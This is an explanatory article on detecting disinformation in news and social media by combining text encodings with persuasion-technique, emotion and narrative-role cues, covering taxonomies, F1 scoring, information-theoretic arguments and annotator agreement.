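# Combining persuasion, emotion and narrative-role cues to detect disinformation in news and social media text

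## The task, the three kinds of cue and how detectors are scored

Disinformation detection is the automatic sorting of news articles and social media posts into disinformation and reliable information. Most detectors use only the words of the text. A language model converts the text into numbers, and a small classifier uses them to choose a class. Some systems also label the rhetorical devices the author uses, the emotions the wording is meant to stir, and the people or groups cast as heroes, villains or victims. Each label is a *cue*, a named feature of how the author writes, and the system stores it separately from the numbers that represent the text.

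Cues might make a detector more accurate, and they give a fact-checker something to inspect beyond a bare probability. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ExTax*, built a detector around all three kinds of cue for both reasons, but they have not yet tested its explanations with fact-checkers.

### What counts as disinformation

Luo and colleagues use the same definition of disinformation as *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025), which gives language models knowledge about persuasion before asking them to judge a text. The definition comes from an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2018, and it covers false, inaccurate or misleading content designed and promoted to harm the public or make a profit. *PCoT* adds the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which requires that the falsehood be verifiable and that the content could cause public harm,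 for example to elections, health or security. Opinions and unproven theories therefore do not count unless their author means to mislead.

Misinformation has the same kind of content as disinformation but is spread without the intent to deceive. A fabricated vaccine story is disinformation when its inventor posts it and misinformation when a worried parent forwards it in good faith. Propaganda is organised communication on behalf of a cause, and it can consist entirely of true statements. Hyperpartisan news takes one political camp's side throughout, and it may also get every fact right. Satire makes false statements that its author does not want anyone to believe. These categories overlap in tone much more than in truthfulness, so a classifier that recognises partisan tone does not necessarily recognise disinformation.

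Intent is the hardest criterion to apply in practice. Modzelewski and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can usually only presume it, and they count any false or manipulative content in their dataset, MultiDis, as disinformation, including honest mistakes. "Disinformation" in a results table thus often means "false or misleading". Luo and colleagues define the task as a function that takes a text and returns 1 for disinformation or 0 for reliable information. The purposes and harms included in the definition of disinformation are not inputs to this function.

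The label also covers the whole text, so an article with eleven accurate paragraphs and one invented one gets a single 1 or 0. For MultiDis, which holds nearly 2,000 English articles from 44 sources, two people judged each article independently, without knowing how the team had rated its source. They agreed fully on about 87% of the articles, and a supervisor settled the differences. For a second dataset, EUDisinfo, the same researchers used verdicts from EUvsDisinfo, the EU's database of pro-Kremlin disinformation. Other datasets give every article the label of its outlet. Based on earlier propaganda research, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) warn in *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* that this can teach a classifier to recognise the outlet.

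### A detector that sees only the text

To find out what cues contribute, researchers need a detector without them, the *text-only baseline*. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder then turns each token into a list of numbers. A common encoder is RoBERTa, a language model Facebook researchers released in 2019, whose large version produces 1,024 numbers per token. The numbers depend on the neighbouring words, so "plant" gets one list next to "vaccine" and another next to "garden".

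Pooling comes next. It condenses the lists for all the tokens into a single list for the text, the *text encoding*. If $s_h$ is the list for token $h$ and $g_h$ is that token's weight, the text encoding is

$$v = \sum_h g_h s_h.$$

Equal weights give a plain average. Some systems keep only the first token's list, and Luo and colleagues let training choose the weights, starting from equal ones. In the last step a classifier computes

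$$p = \sigma(w \cdot v + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the detector outputs "disinformation" when $p$ passes a threshold, usually 0.5. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ matches the known labels as closely as possible.

RoBERTa and related models accept at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words of English. The end of a long article is cut off unless the designers split the article up or feed in only the relevant passage.

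Designers must also decide whether training may change the encoder. A *frozen* encoder keeps the parameters it learnt from general text, and only the parts on top of it learn the new task. Luo and colleagues freeze RoBERTa-large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, and train only about 267,000 on top of it. In a *fine-tuned* system, training adjusts the encoder as well, so the text encoding shifts towards whatever separates the two classes in the training data. Fine-tuning usually gives the stronger detector on familiar data, but it also makes the encoder more likely to learn incidental features of a particular dataset, such as one outlet's house style. It is easier for a cue-based detector to beat a frozen baseline than a fine-tuned one, because a fine-tuned encoder may already have learnt to recognise the loaded words that the cues were meant to flag.

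*Fusion* is any method of combining cues with the text encoding before the classifier decides. The simplest method appends the cue values to the end of $v$, for example extending it from 1,024 numbers to 1,041.

### Persuasion: 23 techniques in six strategies

Piskorski and colleagues sort 23 *persuasion techniques* into six broader *persuasion strategies*, and their list is close to a standard one for persuasion.

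| Strategy | Technique | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on reputation** (targets a person, group or thing instead of the topic) | Name calling or labelling | Pins a loaded label on the target, usually an insult, sometimes a compliment |
| | Guilt by association | Ties the target to something the audience already detests |
| | Casting doubt | Questions the target's competence or credibility |
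| | Appeal to hypocrisy | Accuses the target of inconsistency |
| | Questioning the reputation | Makes strong negative claims about the target's character |
| **Justification** (backs a statement with an appeal) | Flag waving | Appeals to pride in a group or to its benefit |
| | Appeal to authority | Rests the claim on the standing of its source |
| | Appeal to popularity | Argues that everybody agrees, or that nobody disagrees |
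| | Appeal to values | Links the idea to something the audience holds dear |
| | Appeal to fear or prejudice | Sells or rejects an idea through fear or disgust |
| **Simplification** (makes a problem look simpler than it is) | Causal oversimplification | Names one cause where several are at work |
| | False dilemma or no choice | Offers two options, or only one, where more exist |
| | Consequential oversimplification | Predicts an implausible chain of results from a first step |
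| **Distraction** (leads away from the topic) | Strawman | Refutes a position the opponent does not hold |
| | Red herring | Brings in an irrelevant subject |
| | Whataboutism | Meets criticism with a counter-accusation to change the subject |
| **Call** (urges action or a way of thinking, without argument) | Slogans | Uses a short, striking phrase |
| | Conversation killer | Shuts discussion down with a stock phrase |
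| | Appeal to time | Insists that the moment to act has come |
| **Manipulative wording** (works through the choice of words) | Loaded language | Chooses words with a strong emotional charge |
| | Obfuscation, vagueness or confusion | Stays unclear on purpose |
| | Exaggeration or minimisation | Inflates or plays down |
| | Repetition | Repeats a message in the hope that it sticks |

Annotators mark the exact words where a persuasion technique appears, so a single article can have dozens of labels. For Piskorski and colleagues, annotators marked more than 37,000 passages in 1,612 news articles in six languages.

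Some persuasion techniques are hard to tell apart. Name calling and loaded language, for example, both depend on charged words. *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, the annotators' handbook by Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), separates them by the rule that name calling only characterises its subject. "Crooked minister" is name calling, whereas the "looting" of the treasury is loaded language.

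The list of 23 techniques is one of several. An earlier list had 18, and its whataboutism category combined accusations of hypocrisy with changes of subject, which Piskorski and colleagues separated. The organisers of a later competition on Slavic languages added false equivalence and appeal to pity in their *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy*, and *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) uses the resulting list of 25. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) has a separately developed list of 48 strategies, with counterparts for 20 of the 23 techniques, seven of them only partial. The six strategies that group the 23 techniques have changed less than the techniques themselves, and both Modzelewski and colleagues and Luo and colleagues work at the level of strategies.

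### Emotion: named feelings or two scales

Emotion researchers describe feelings either as discrete emotions, which are named categories such as anger or sadness, or as positions on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). The two-scale scheme is compact, but it puts fear and anger in almost the same place, since both are unpleasant and agitated.

Luo and colleagues choose discrete emotions. They cite research in which anger pushed readers of false stories towards quick, unreflective reactions, while sadness encouraged deliberation. They also cite a Facebook study in which discrete emotions predicted the spread of posts better than valence or arousal did. These findings about readers' reactions make discrete emotions a reasonable choice for a detector, but they do not show that the labels separate disinformation from reliable news any better than valence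 and arousal would.

Their list contains five emotions: fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness. Fear involves an immediate threat, while anxiety involves an uncertain one, such as a hidden danger in an everyday habit. Hope is included because false cures and miracle alternatives exploit it. Unlike the persuasion techniques, this list is not an established standard, and other researchers draw up their own.

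An emotion label can also describe either the feeling a writer expresses or the feeling the text is meant to arouse. "I was terrified when the results came back" expresses fear but may arouse only sympathy, while "Your tap water is killing you" is clearly meant to frighten the reader and doesn't express the writer's own feelings. Luo and colleagues label the emotions that the language seems designed to trigger, so their labels depend on a guess about how a reader would react.

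### Narrative roles

The simplest scheme has three roles, hero, villain and victim. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, trace it to the Narrative Policy Framework, a political-science theory of how stories work in policy debates. That framework condensed older lists of character types from the study of storytelling. Otmakhova and Frermann allow at most one main character for each role.

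Narrative roles reflect the view of the text's author, however odd it is. In one example, a news article suggests that wildlife copes well with a warming climate. Sceptical scientists are the hero and environmental activists are the villain. The animals, an obvious candidate for victim, get no role because the author believes that higher temperatures do them good.

*Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides narrative roles much more finely, into 22 types under three headings. The six *protagonists* are the guardian, martyr, peacemaker, rebel, underdog and virtuous figure. The twelve *antagonists* are the instigator, conspirator, tyrant, foreign adversary, traitor, spy, saboteur, terrorist, deceiver, bigot, corrupt figure and incompetent figure. The four *innocents* are the victim, who suffers physical or economic harm; the scapegoat, who takes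 unjust blame; the exploited; and the forgotten.

An entity's role also depends on how the article portrays it. Mahmoud and colleagues observe that the climate activist Greta Thunberg would be a rebel in a sympathetic article and an instigator in a hostile one. Their annotators label only named people, organisations and places, or groups that take their name from one ("Western countries"), and only if they are central to the story. Unnamed groups such as "migrants" get no role. This is a real limitation for detecting disinformation, because so many false stories concern such groups.

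Luo and colleagues merge the 22 roles into six groups for their detector. Guardians, peacemakers and virtuous figures become "ethical stabilizers", and rebels, martyrs and underdogs become "altruistic catalysts". The detector splits the antagonists into overt aggressors, deceptive subversives and "institutional toxins" (the corrupt and the incompetent), and combines all four kinds of innocent into one group of sufferers. It then describes each text with 17 numbers, one for each of the six strategies, five emotions and six role groups. These show whether a text contains a given type of villain, but no longer who the villain is or which words portray them that way.

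### One post, three sets of labels

Take an invented post about an invented town:

> Greenmoor Council is poisoning our children! Its corrupt bosses hid the lead in our water for years, then sacked Anna Holt, the brave nurse who spoke out. Now is the time to throw them out.

Labelling it by hand with the persuasion techniques, the five aroused emotions and the 22 roles gives something like this.

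| Phrase | Persuasion techniques | Emotions | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Greenmoor Council is poisoning our children" | Questioning the reputation; loaded language ("poisoning"); appeal to fear | Fear, anger | Council: corrupt |
| "Its corrupt bosses hid the lead in our water for years" | Name calling ("corrupt bosses"); questioning the reputation | Anger, anxiety | Council: conspirator |
| "sacked Anna Holt, the brave nurse who spoke out" | Name calling (a flattering label) | Anger | Holt: virtuous, perhaps martyr |
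| "Now is the time to throw them out" | Appeal to time | Anger | None |

The first phrase alone is labelled with three techniques, two emotions and a role. Such overlap is normal, and the handbook by Piskorski and colleagues provides for nested labels. The three kinds of cue are therefore far from independent. The word "poisoning", for example, contributes to nearly every label in the first row.

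Several of these labels depend on rules that are not obvious. The post counts as an appeal to fear only because it ends with a demand. The technique belongs to the justification strategy, so the fear must justify something, and frightening words alone do not qualify. Holt counts as virtuous because Mahmoud and colleagues assign that role to whistleblowers whom a text presents favourably. The children are clearly victims under the hero-villain-victim triad, but they have no role in the table because the post does not name them. The two-scale emotion scheme would reduce fear, anger and anxiety to "unpleasant and agitated".

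Every label in the table would stay the same whether laboratory records proved that the council hid the lead or the water was clean and Anna Holt did not exist. Piskorski and colleagues tell their annotators not to confuse the work with fact-checking and not to use outside knowledge, and they illustrate the appeal to time with a passage from Martin Luther King. A sentence with no cues, such as "Tests in March found no lead in Greenmoor's water", could also be a deliberate lie. Cues can help a detector only to the extent that people who spread falsehoods write differently, on average, from people who do not.

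### Precision, recall and macro F1

Suppose a test set contains 100 texts, 30 of them disinformation, and a detector sorts them as follows.

| | Verdict: disinformation | Verdict: reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Really disinformation (30) | 20 | 10 |
| Really reliable (70) | 5 | 65 |

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct: 20 of 25, or 0.80. *Recall* is the share of the disinformation that the detector catches: 20 of 30, or 0.67. A detector can buy either at the expense of the other, by raising the alarm rarely or constantly, so researchers combine the two into the *F1 score*,

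$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is 0.73 here and stays low whenever one of its ingredients is low. The same sums for the reliable class give a precision of 65/75, a recall of 65/70 and an F1 of 0.90. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the two class scores, (0.73 + 0.90)/2, or 0.81.

This detector's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, would be 0.85. A useless detector that calls every text reliable would still have an accuracy of 0.70, but its macro F1 would be only 0.41, the average of its F1 scores of 0 on the disinformation class and 0.82 on the reliable class.

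With more than two labels, macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all of them, so rare labels count as much as common ones. *Micro F1* pools the decisions for all labels before computing the score, so common labels dominate. The two scores can differ widely. For example, the tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) labels the 23 persuasion techniques with a micro F1 of 41.8 out of 100 and a macro F1 of 23.7.

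None of these scores carries over directly to a live news feed. The five test sets that Modzelewski and colleagues use contain between 21% and 55% disinformation. If only 1% of texts were disinformation, and the example detector's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would drop from 0.80 to about 0.09, meaning that about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

Evidence about cues usually comes from *ablations*, experiments that add or remove one part of a system and compare the scores. Authors report the difference either in percentage points or as a percentage of the baseline score. Modzelewski and colleagues raise the average F1 of their language models from 0.711 to 0.815 by supplying persuasion knowledge. That is a gain of 10.4 points, or about 15% in relative terms, and their abstract gives the relative figure. Luo and colleagues report a gain in points. Their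 detector's macro F1 of 0.846 is 3.1 points above that of a text-only RoBERTa-large, or 3.8% in relative terms. Comparing "15%" with "3.1" makes the first gain look almost five times as large as the second, when in points it is a little over three times as large. Even the comparison in points is loose, because one pair of scores is F1 and the other macro F1.

A gain also has to be compared with the variation between runs, because training starts from random values and the same system scores differently each time. In Luo and colleagues' runs, adding the cues raised the score by 3.1 points over the text-only baseline, which had a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

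## Why cues drawn from a text could help a model that already reads it

Even if people who spread falsehoods write differently, cues improve a detector only when it has missed or underused that difference in the text. Psychologists have evidence about the difference, but most of it is indirect because they study readers. Information theory addresses whether a detector can miss information already in its input.

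### Anger, fear and blame

Luo and colleagues base part of their case for emotion cues on the Appraisal-Tendency Framework, which *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making* (Han, Lerner and Keltner, 2006) describes in detail. In this theory, each emotion leads people to interpret events in a characteristic way, and this tendency outlasts its cause and influences later, unrelated judgements. Angry people feel certain about what happened and believe that a person controlled it, while frightened people feel uncertain and believe that circumstances did.

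Emotions linked to certainty, such as anger, make people think less. In one experiment that Han and colleagues review, participants wrote about an event that had made them either angry or worried, then answered what looked like an unrelated opinion survey. The angry participants relied more than the anxious ones on the expertise of a source, a typical mental shortcut. Anger therefore suits a writer who doesn't want readers to check. Fear doesn't, at least not for this reason, because the framework groups fear, hope, anxiety and sadness with uncertainty and predicts that they lead to more careful thought. Only one of Luo and colleagues' five emotions therefore encourages mental shortcuts in this way.

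Fear can persuade people. *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* cites an analysis of 127 studies in which fear appeals shifted attitudes and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the threat.

Blame connects emotion to narrative roles. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) reports that the angrier people are, the more they hold others responsible for a bad event, and that this blame makes them angrier still. A writer who wants angry readers therefore needs a villain. The invented Greenmoor post casts the council as the villain, and calling its bosses corrupt also discredits in advance the people best placed to deny the story. The plainest reason to expect persuasion techniques in disinformation is that a writer without evidence, such as laboratory records, has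 to offer something else, such as an attack, a borrowed authority or a demand to act now.

### Do emotional stories fool people?

The evidence is mixed. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked some participants to judge headlines by emotion and others by reason, and gave a control group neither instruction. Across four experiments with 3,884 people, the emotion group rated fake headlines 1.32 points above the bottom of a six-point scale, compared with 1.20 for the control group. The two groups' ratings of real headlines did not differ detectably. The effect was absent in the one experiment that recruited from a different online panel.

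An earlier study in the same paper found that people in a more emotional mood, whatever the emotion, tended to believe more fake news. Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, could not reproduce this with 422 people in Austria and news about COVID-19, although they asked about mood over the past few days instead of the present moment. Their participants did get angrier at false stories than at true ones. But when asked for their first thoughts, many wrote words like "nonsense" and "fake", so much of the anger came from people who had recognized the story as false. Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues, in *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, found that stronger emotional responses to a headline, except for anger, generally went with a poorer ability to tell true from false.

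These researchers measured or manipulated what readers feel, but a detector works from the wording. In *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of headlines while keeping the factual claim the same. Readers believed the emotional versions less, by 0.35 points on a six-point scale for false headlines and 0.14 for true ones. On X, though, posts with more emotional language got more likes and retweets. Their model predicted about 2,300 retweets for a post with little negative language and about 3,000 for one with a lot.

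Emotional wording can help a detector if people who spread falsehoods use it more, whether or not it persuades anyone. Someone who earns money from attention has a reason to write angrily even if it makes them less credible, while a newspaper that depends on its readers' continued trust has a reason to hold back. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument and rhetoric in health misinformation than in factual information. But honest writers also get angry, often with good cause, so any difference will be one of degree.

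### An ideal classifier learns nothing from the cues

Even if the difference is real, it's not obvious what an "anger" label could add, because the detector already has the whole text, including every angry word.

Let $Y$ be the true class, $T$ the text and $C$ the cues. The *mutual information* $I(Y;T)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the class. With equal numbers of true and false texts there is one bit of uncertainty to remove. The chain rule, a standard result that *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) covers, splits the information in the text and cues together into two parts:

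$$I(Y;T,C) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;C \mid T).$$

The last term is what the cues reveal about the class to someone who already has the text. If the cues are a function of the text, $C = f(T)$, that person could work them out unaided. They reveal nothing further, the last term is zero, and

$$I(Y;T,C) = I(Y;T).$$

An ideal classifier that has read the Greenmoor post gains no information from the 17 numbers that Luo and colleagues compute from it. With the numbers alone, it would do no better than with the text, because processing data never adds information about something else. This is the data processing inequality, $I(Y;C) \le I(Y;T)$.

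The equation still holds if a language model labels the same text differently on two occasions, as long as the random variation is unrelated to whether the text is disinformation. It also holds for a more capable labeller. Only a cue that draws on something outside the text, such as the history of the account that posted it, can supply new information.

But "ideal" here means a classifier that knows the exact probability of disinformation for every possible text. Nobody has one.

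### What a real classifier can gain

Detectors often work from less than the whole text, because truncation and pooling can both discard information. A cue labeled from the full article can restore some of what the encoding lost. In Luo and colleagues' system, however, language models label the training texts, but the cue values that reach the classifier are predicted from RoBERTa's output, so they cannot contain anything that RoBERTa lost. If they help, it must be for another reason.

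One candidate is that information can be present and yet hard to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory it carries as much information as the decrypted one, because unlimited computation could crack it, yet any real reader does far better with the plain text. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of models that the reader is able to use:

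$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T).$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average prediction error that any model in the family can reach without the text, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T)$ is the lowest with it. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible model, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information and the objection stands. If $\mathcal{V}$ is limited, processing the text can create usable information.

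A classifier that only counts words cannot distinguish an article that calls migrants vermin from one that reports and condemns the insult. A cue that marks whether the article itself makes the attack would give the classifier information it cannot get from word counts. RoBERTa is much more capable than a word counter, so a cue adds less to it.

Cues could also help when labelled data is scarce. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far usable information measured on a sample can stray from its true value. The bound is looser for more complex families of models, and four times as much data typically halves it. The models that fine-tuning RoBERTa-large can produce form a very complex family, and a few thousand labelled texts may not be enough to distinguish real patterns from chance ones. The theorem shows that a simpler model needs fewer examples before its results can be trusted, but it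 doesn't show that cues help.

Cues drawn from a text can help a classifier handle rare phrases. Suppose writers attack reputations with hundreds of different insults, each of which appears in one text in 500. A training set of 200 texts has about a two-in-three chance of missing any given insult, and a classifier trained only on those texts would then learn nothing about it. An "attack on reputation" cue groups all the insults into one feature that is common enough to learn from. In a training set of 20,000 texts, each insult would appear about 40 times, so the cue would help much less.

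The cue can group insults together only if the labeller recognises them, so it depends on what the labeller has learnt. A large language model has been trained on far more text than any disinformation dataset contains, and its labels pass some of the distinctions it has learnt to the small classifier, along with its mistakes. Luo and colleagues combine four models to reduce labelling noise, but acknowledge that this cannot correct biases that all four share. A language model that recognises a famous hoax may also be more likely to label its wording manipulative. The cue would then partly reflect the model's judgement of the story, so a gain in accuracy would be weak evidence that rhetoric helps detection.

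### A topic word and a cue

Cues may also be more stable than vocabulary. Suppose a classifier trains on texts about vaccines, half of them false. The word "mercury" appears in 80% of the false texts and 20% of the true ones, and attacks on reputation appear in 70% of the false texts and 40% of the true ones. The classifier is then applied to stories about contaminated fish, where "mercury" appears in half of the false texts and half of the true ones, but attacks on reputation appear at the same rates as before.

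A rule that labels a text false if it contains "mercury" and true otherwise is right about 80% of the false vaccine texts and 80% of the true ones. On texts about fish, it is right about half of each, which is no better than chance. If the rule uses the cue instead of the word, it is right about 70% of the false texts and 60% of the true ones on both topics, an accuracy of 65%.

A detector normally gets both the word "mercury" and the cue, which looks safer, and training determines how much weight each receives. "Mercury" is four times as common in false vaccine texts as in true ones, and its absence is four times as common in true ones. The cue is weaker evidence, since its presence favours "false" by 1.75 to 1 and its absence favours "true" by 2 to 1. If the two are independent within each class, the word outweighs the cue whenever they disagree, so adding the stable cue changes none of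 the verdicts. The combined detector scores 80% on vaccines and 50% on fish, the same as the word alone.

Several cues together can outweigh the word "mercury". With three independent cues as strong as this one, a text that contains "mercury" but none of the cues is classified as true, and a text that has all three cues but not "mercury" is classified as false.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy on vaccines | Accuracy on fish |
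|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 80% | 50% |
| One cue alone | 65% | 65% |
| Word and one cue | 80% | 50% |
| Word and three independent cues | 82% | 62% |

The three cues add 2 points on the familiar topic and 12 on the new one. Real cues would add less because they overlap, as the labels for the Greenmoor post did, and three cues that always occur together add no more than one would.

All of this assumes that the cue behaves the same way everywhere. If attacks appear in 70% of both true and false texts, as they might in campaign speeches, the cue's accuracy falls to 50%. If false texts use them less than true ones, because their writers imitate dry scientific prose, it falls below 50% and the cue does harm. A rise of 20 points in both classes is less serious, because the rule still scores 65% on balanced data, though it now raises false alarms on 60% of true texts instead of 40%.

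### Where gains should appear and disappear

The argument makes predictions that experiments can contradict:

- The gain should be largest with few labelled examples and shrink as their number grows.
- It should be larger over a frozen encoder than over a fine-tuned one.
- It should be larger on a new topic than on a familiar one, unless the classifier has learnt to trust topic words so heavily that the cues never change its verdict.
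- It should vanish, or turn into a loss, wherever the difference in cue frequency between true and false texts closes. A change of genre or language could do this, and so could rewriting a false story in neutral prose.

One result fits the idea that cues help most where other knowledge is scarce. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, a language model rated how believable it found claims about events after its training data ended. Teaching it about persuasion strategies widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims by 1.24 points on a seven-point scale when it reported having no relevant facts, and by 0.87 points when it knew something about the subject. This tests the idea only loosely, because the experiment taught the strategies through a prompt and did not train a classifier.

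An equally large gain on plentiful, familiar data would be harder to explain, and would suggest that the benefit came from the system's extra trainable parts or from the labelling model's assessment of the story. A fair test would have to rule out both.

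## How accurately machines label persuasion, emotion and roles

A fair test also needs accurate cue labels. Programs label the cues for detectors because there are too many posts for people to label. Researchers judge these programs by comparing their labels with those of human annotators, who often disagree with one another.

### How far people agree

Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, studied the roughly 40 people who marked the 23 persuasion techniques in the six-language news corpus. Most were media analysts, researchers or linguists, and all of them trained on a 60-page handbook. At least two labelled each article independently. The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha,

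$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if annotators handed out the same labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The annotators reached 0.342, so they disagreed about two-thirds as much as chance would have produced. The usual recommendation is at least 0.667.

That figure is for the first drafts of the labels. A more experienced annotator, the curator, then settled the differences in each article with the people who had labelled it, and a final check compared near-identical passages across the whole corpus. When two of the curators labelled articles themselves, their agreement was 0.588, which is the best available estimate of how consistent the finished labels are.

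Annotators disagree about some persuasion techniques far more than others. Stefanovitch and Piskorski counted how often two annotators gave different labels to a passage they had both marked at almost the same length. The labels differed in 4% of cases for loaded language, 8% for name calling and 9% for appeals to fear, but in 43% for casting doubt, 44% for repetition and 50% for both red herrings and whataboutism. These rates leave out passages that only one annotator marked, which helps explain why annotators seem to agree almost completely on loaded language in a corpus with an alpha of 0.342.

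Departures from the handbook caused more of the disagreements than matters of taste did. Some media analysts used background knowledge or slipped into fact-checking. Others took "simplification" literally and marked any passage that seemed too simple, although the handbook limits the label to particular patterns of faulty logic. Several missed the rule that "hardly anyone believes this" counts as an appeal to popularity. Repetition was difficult because its definition covers two quite different things.

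Agreement on narrative roles is somewhat better but still moderate. Mahmoud and colleagues built a corpus of 1,378 articles about the war in Ukraine or climate change, in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, European Portuguese and Russian, with 5,856 labelled mentions of people, organisations and places. Two annotators read each article, and their labels were counted as covering the same mention if the marked passages shared at least half their length. Alpha was 0.558 overall. It was between 0.44 and 0.47 in four languages and 0.733 in Bulgarian, and the researchers attribute the higher Bulgarian figure to the small number of entities in that language.

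The team found articles for the corpus partly by using a program that scores how persuasive a text is, so villains and heroes are probably easier to find in the corpus than in a typical newspaper. Within the "innocent" group, 84% of the labels are "victim", leaving few examples of the scapegoat, the exploited and the forgotten.

### Persuasion techniques, word by word

A program that labels persuasion techniques has to find several of them in the same few words. Nikolaidis, Piskorski and Stefanovitch (2024), in *Exploring the Usability of Persuasion Techniques for Downstream Misinformation-related Classification Tasks*, use XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, as the encoder. From the list of numbers $s_h$ for each token $h$, the classifier computes a separate probability for each technique $k$,

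$$p_{h,k} = \sigma(w_k \cdot s_h + b_k).$$

So each token gets 23 probabilities, which need not add up to one. This *multi-label* classification allows overlapping techniques, like those in the Greenmoor post, whereas a *multi-class* classifier would assign each token only one technique.

The classifier reads long articles in windows that overlap by half, so a phrase that one window cuts off appears whole in the next. It assigns a technique to a token when the technique's probability passes a threshold. The researchers lowered this threshold from the default of 0.5 to 0.35, which finds more techniques but also raises more false alarms. Each sentence receives every technique label that the classifier assigned to any of its tokens.

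They tested the classifier on data from SemEval-2023 Task 3, a language-processing contest to which 41 teams submitted results (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023). The classifier would have placed in the top three on both micro and macro F1 in all six languages for which the organisers had supplied training articles.

| Language | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.376 | 0.183 |
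| French | 0.454 | 0.355 |
| German | 0.485 | 0.311 |
| Italian | 0.543 | 0.358 |
| Polish | 0.412 | 0.282 |
| Russian | 0.369 | 0.230 |

The Italian micro F1 is 17 points above the English one. Different people labelled different articles in each language, so the gap doesn't show that Italian rhetoric is easier to recognise.

In every language the macro score is well below the micro score, because the classifier does better on common techniques than on rare ones. A labeller that scored 0.70 on five common techniques and 0.05 on the other 18 would have a macro F1 of 0.19, about the same as the English result. Rare techniques have few training examples, and splitting the data by language leaves even fewer for each classifier. The competition's winning system, *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, addressed this by training one large XLM-RoBERTa on all the languages together. Its designers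 also set separate thresholds for Spanish, Greek and Georgian, which the organisers revealed only at the test stage.

Stefanovitch and Piskorski found that, with a few exceptions, classifiers scored highest on the persuasion techniques that annotators labelled most consistently. One exception is casting doubt, which classifiers label well although annotators often disagree about it. Annotators probably disagree because doubt is often part of another technique.

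*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* describes a tool that fact-checkers already use. Its persuasion classifier has a macro F1 of about 24 out of 100, averaged over nine languages, three of which were absent from its training data. The tool's classifier for nine broad topics, such as security or health, has a macro F1 of 60. The tool highlights the sentences in which it finds a persuasion technique, and users can hide the less confident labels with a slider. A related service, GATE Cloud's *Multilingual Persuasion Technique Classifier*, accepts text in 104 languages but works best in the six it was trained on.

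### Asking a language model about six strategies

Modzelewski and colleagues set an easier task, asking five language models whether each of the six strategies appeared anywhere in an article. They compared the answers with human labels for 536 English articles from the 2023 competition. A prompt that only named the strategies gave an average micro F1 of 0.664. Six separate prompts, each defining one strategy and its techniques, gave 0.689. A single long prompt with all the definitions scored highest, at 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.035 across the five models.

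The scores of 0.722 for prompting and 0.376 for a trained classifier do not show that prompting works twice as well, because the language models chose from six labels instead of 23 and did not have to locate anything. Coarse labels also hide some mistakes. Annotators often confuse casting doubt with questioning the reputation, but both are attacks on reputation, so the strategy label is the same. Confusing name calling with loaded language still produces an error, because they belong to different strategies.

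A high score is also easy to get when most articles contain most strategies. Suppose a strategy is present in a share $q$ of all the article-strategy pairs. A labeller that answered "yes" every time would have a precision of $q$ and a recall of 1, and therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

With $q = 0.5$ this is 0.67, and with $q = 0.6$ it is 0.75, which is higher than the best prompt's score. The full six-language corpus averages about 23 labelled passages per article, so a high $q$ is plausible. Without the figure for the English articles, or a macro F1, it is hard to tell how much skill the 0.722 represents.

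The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Luo and colleagues reused the persuasion prompt with four newer models but did not compare the answers with human labels. The prompt defines each technique in about a sentence, so the models had much less guidance than the annotators, who had a 60-page handbook.

### Heroes and villains

Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa to label the roles of mentions that human annotators had found. The input was the name, the article's title and some surrounding text. Given the surrounding paragraph, the model correctly sorted 75% of mentions into protagonist, antagonist or innocent, three groups of fairly similar size. Given the whole document, it got 72% right, perhaps because XLM-RoBERTa has a 512-token limit. On the 22 detailed roles, the model given the paragraph had a micro F1 of 0.42 and a macro F1 of 0.24.

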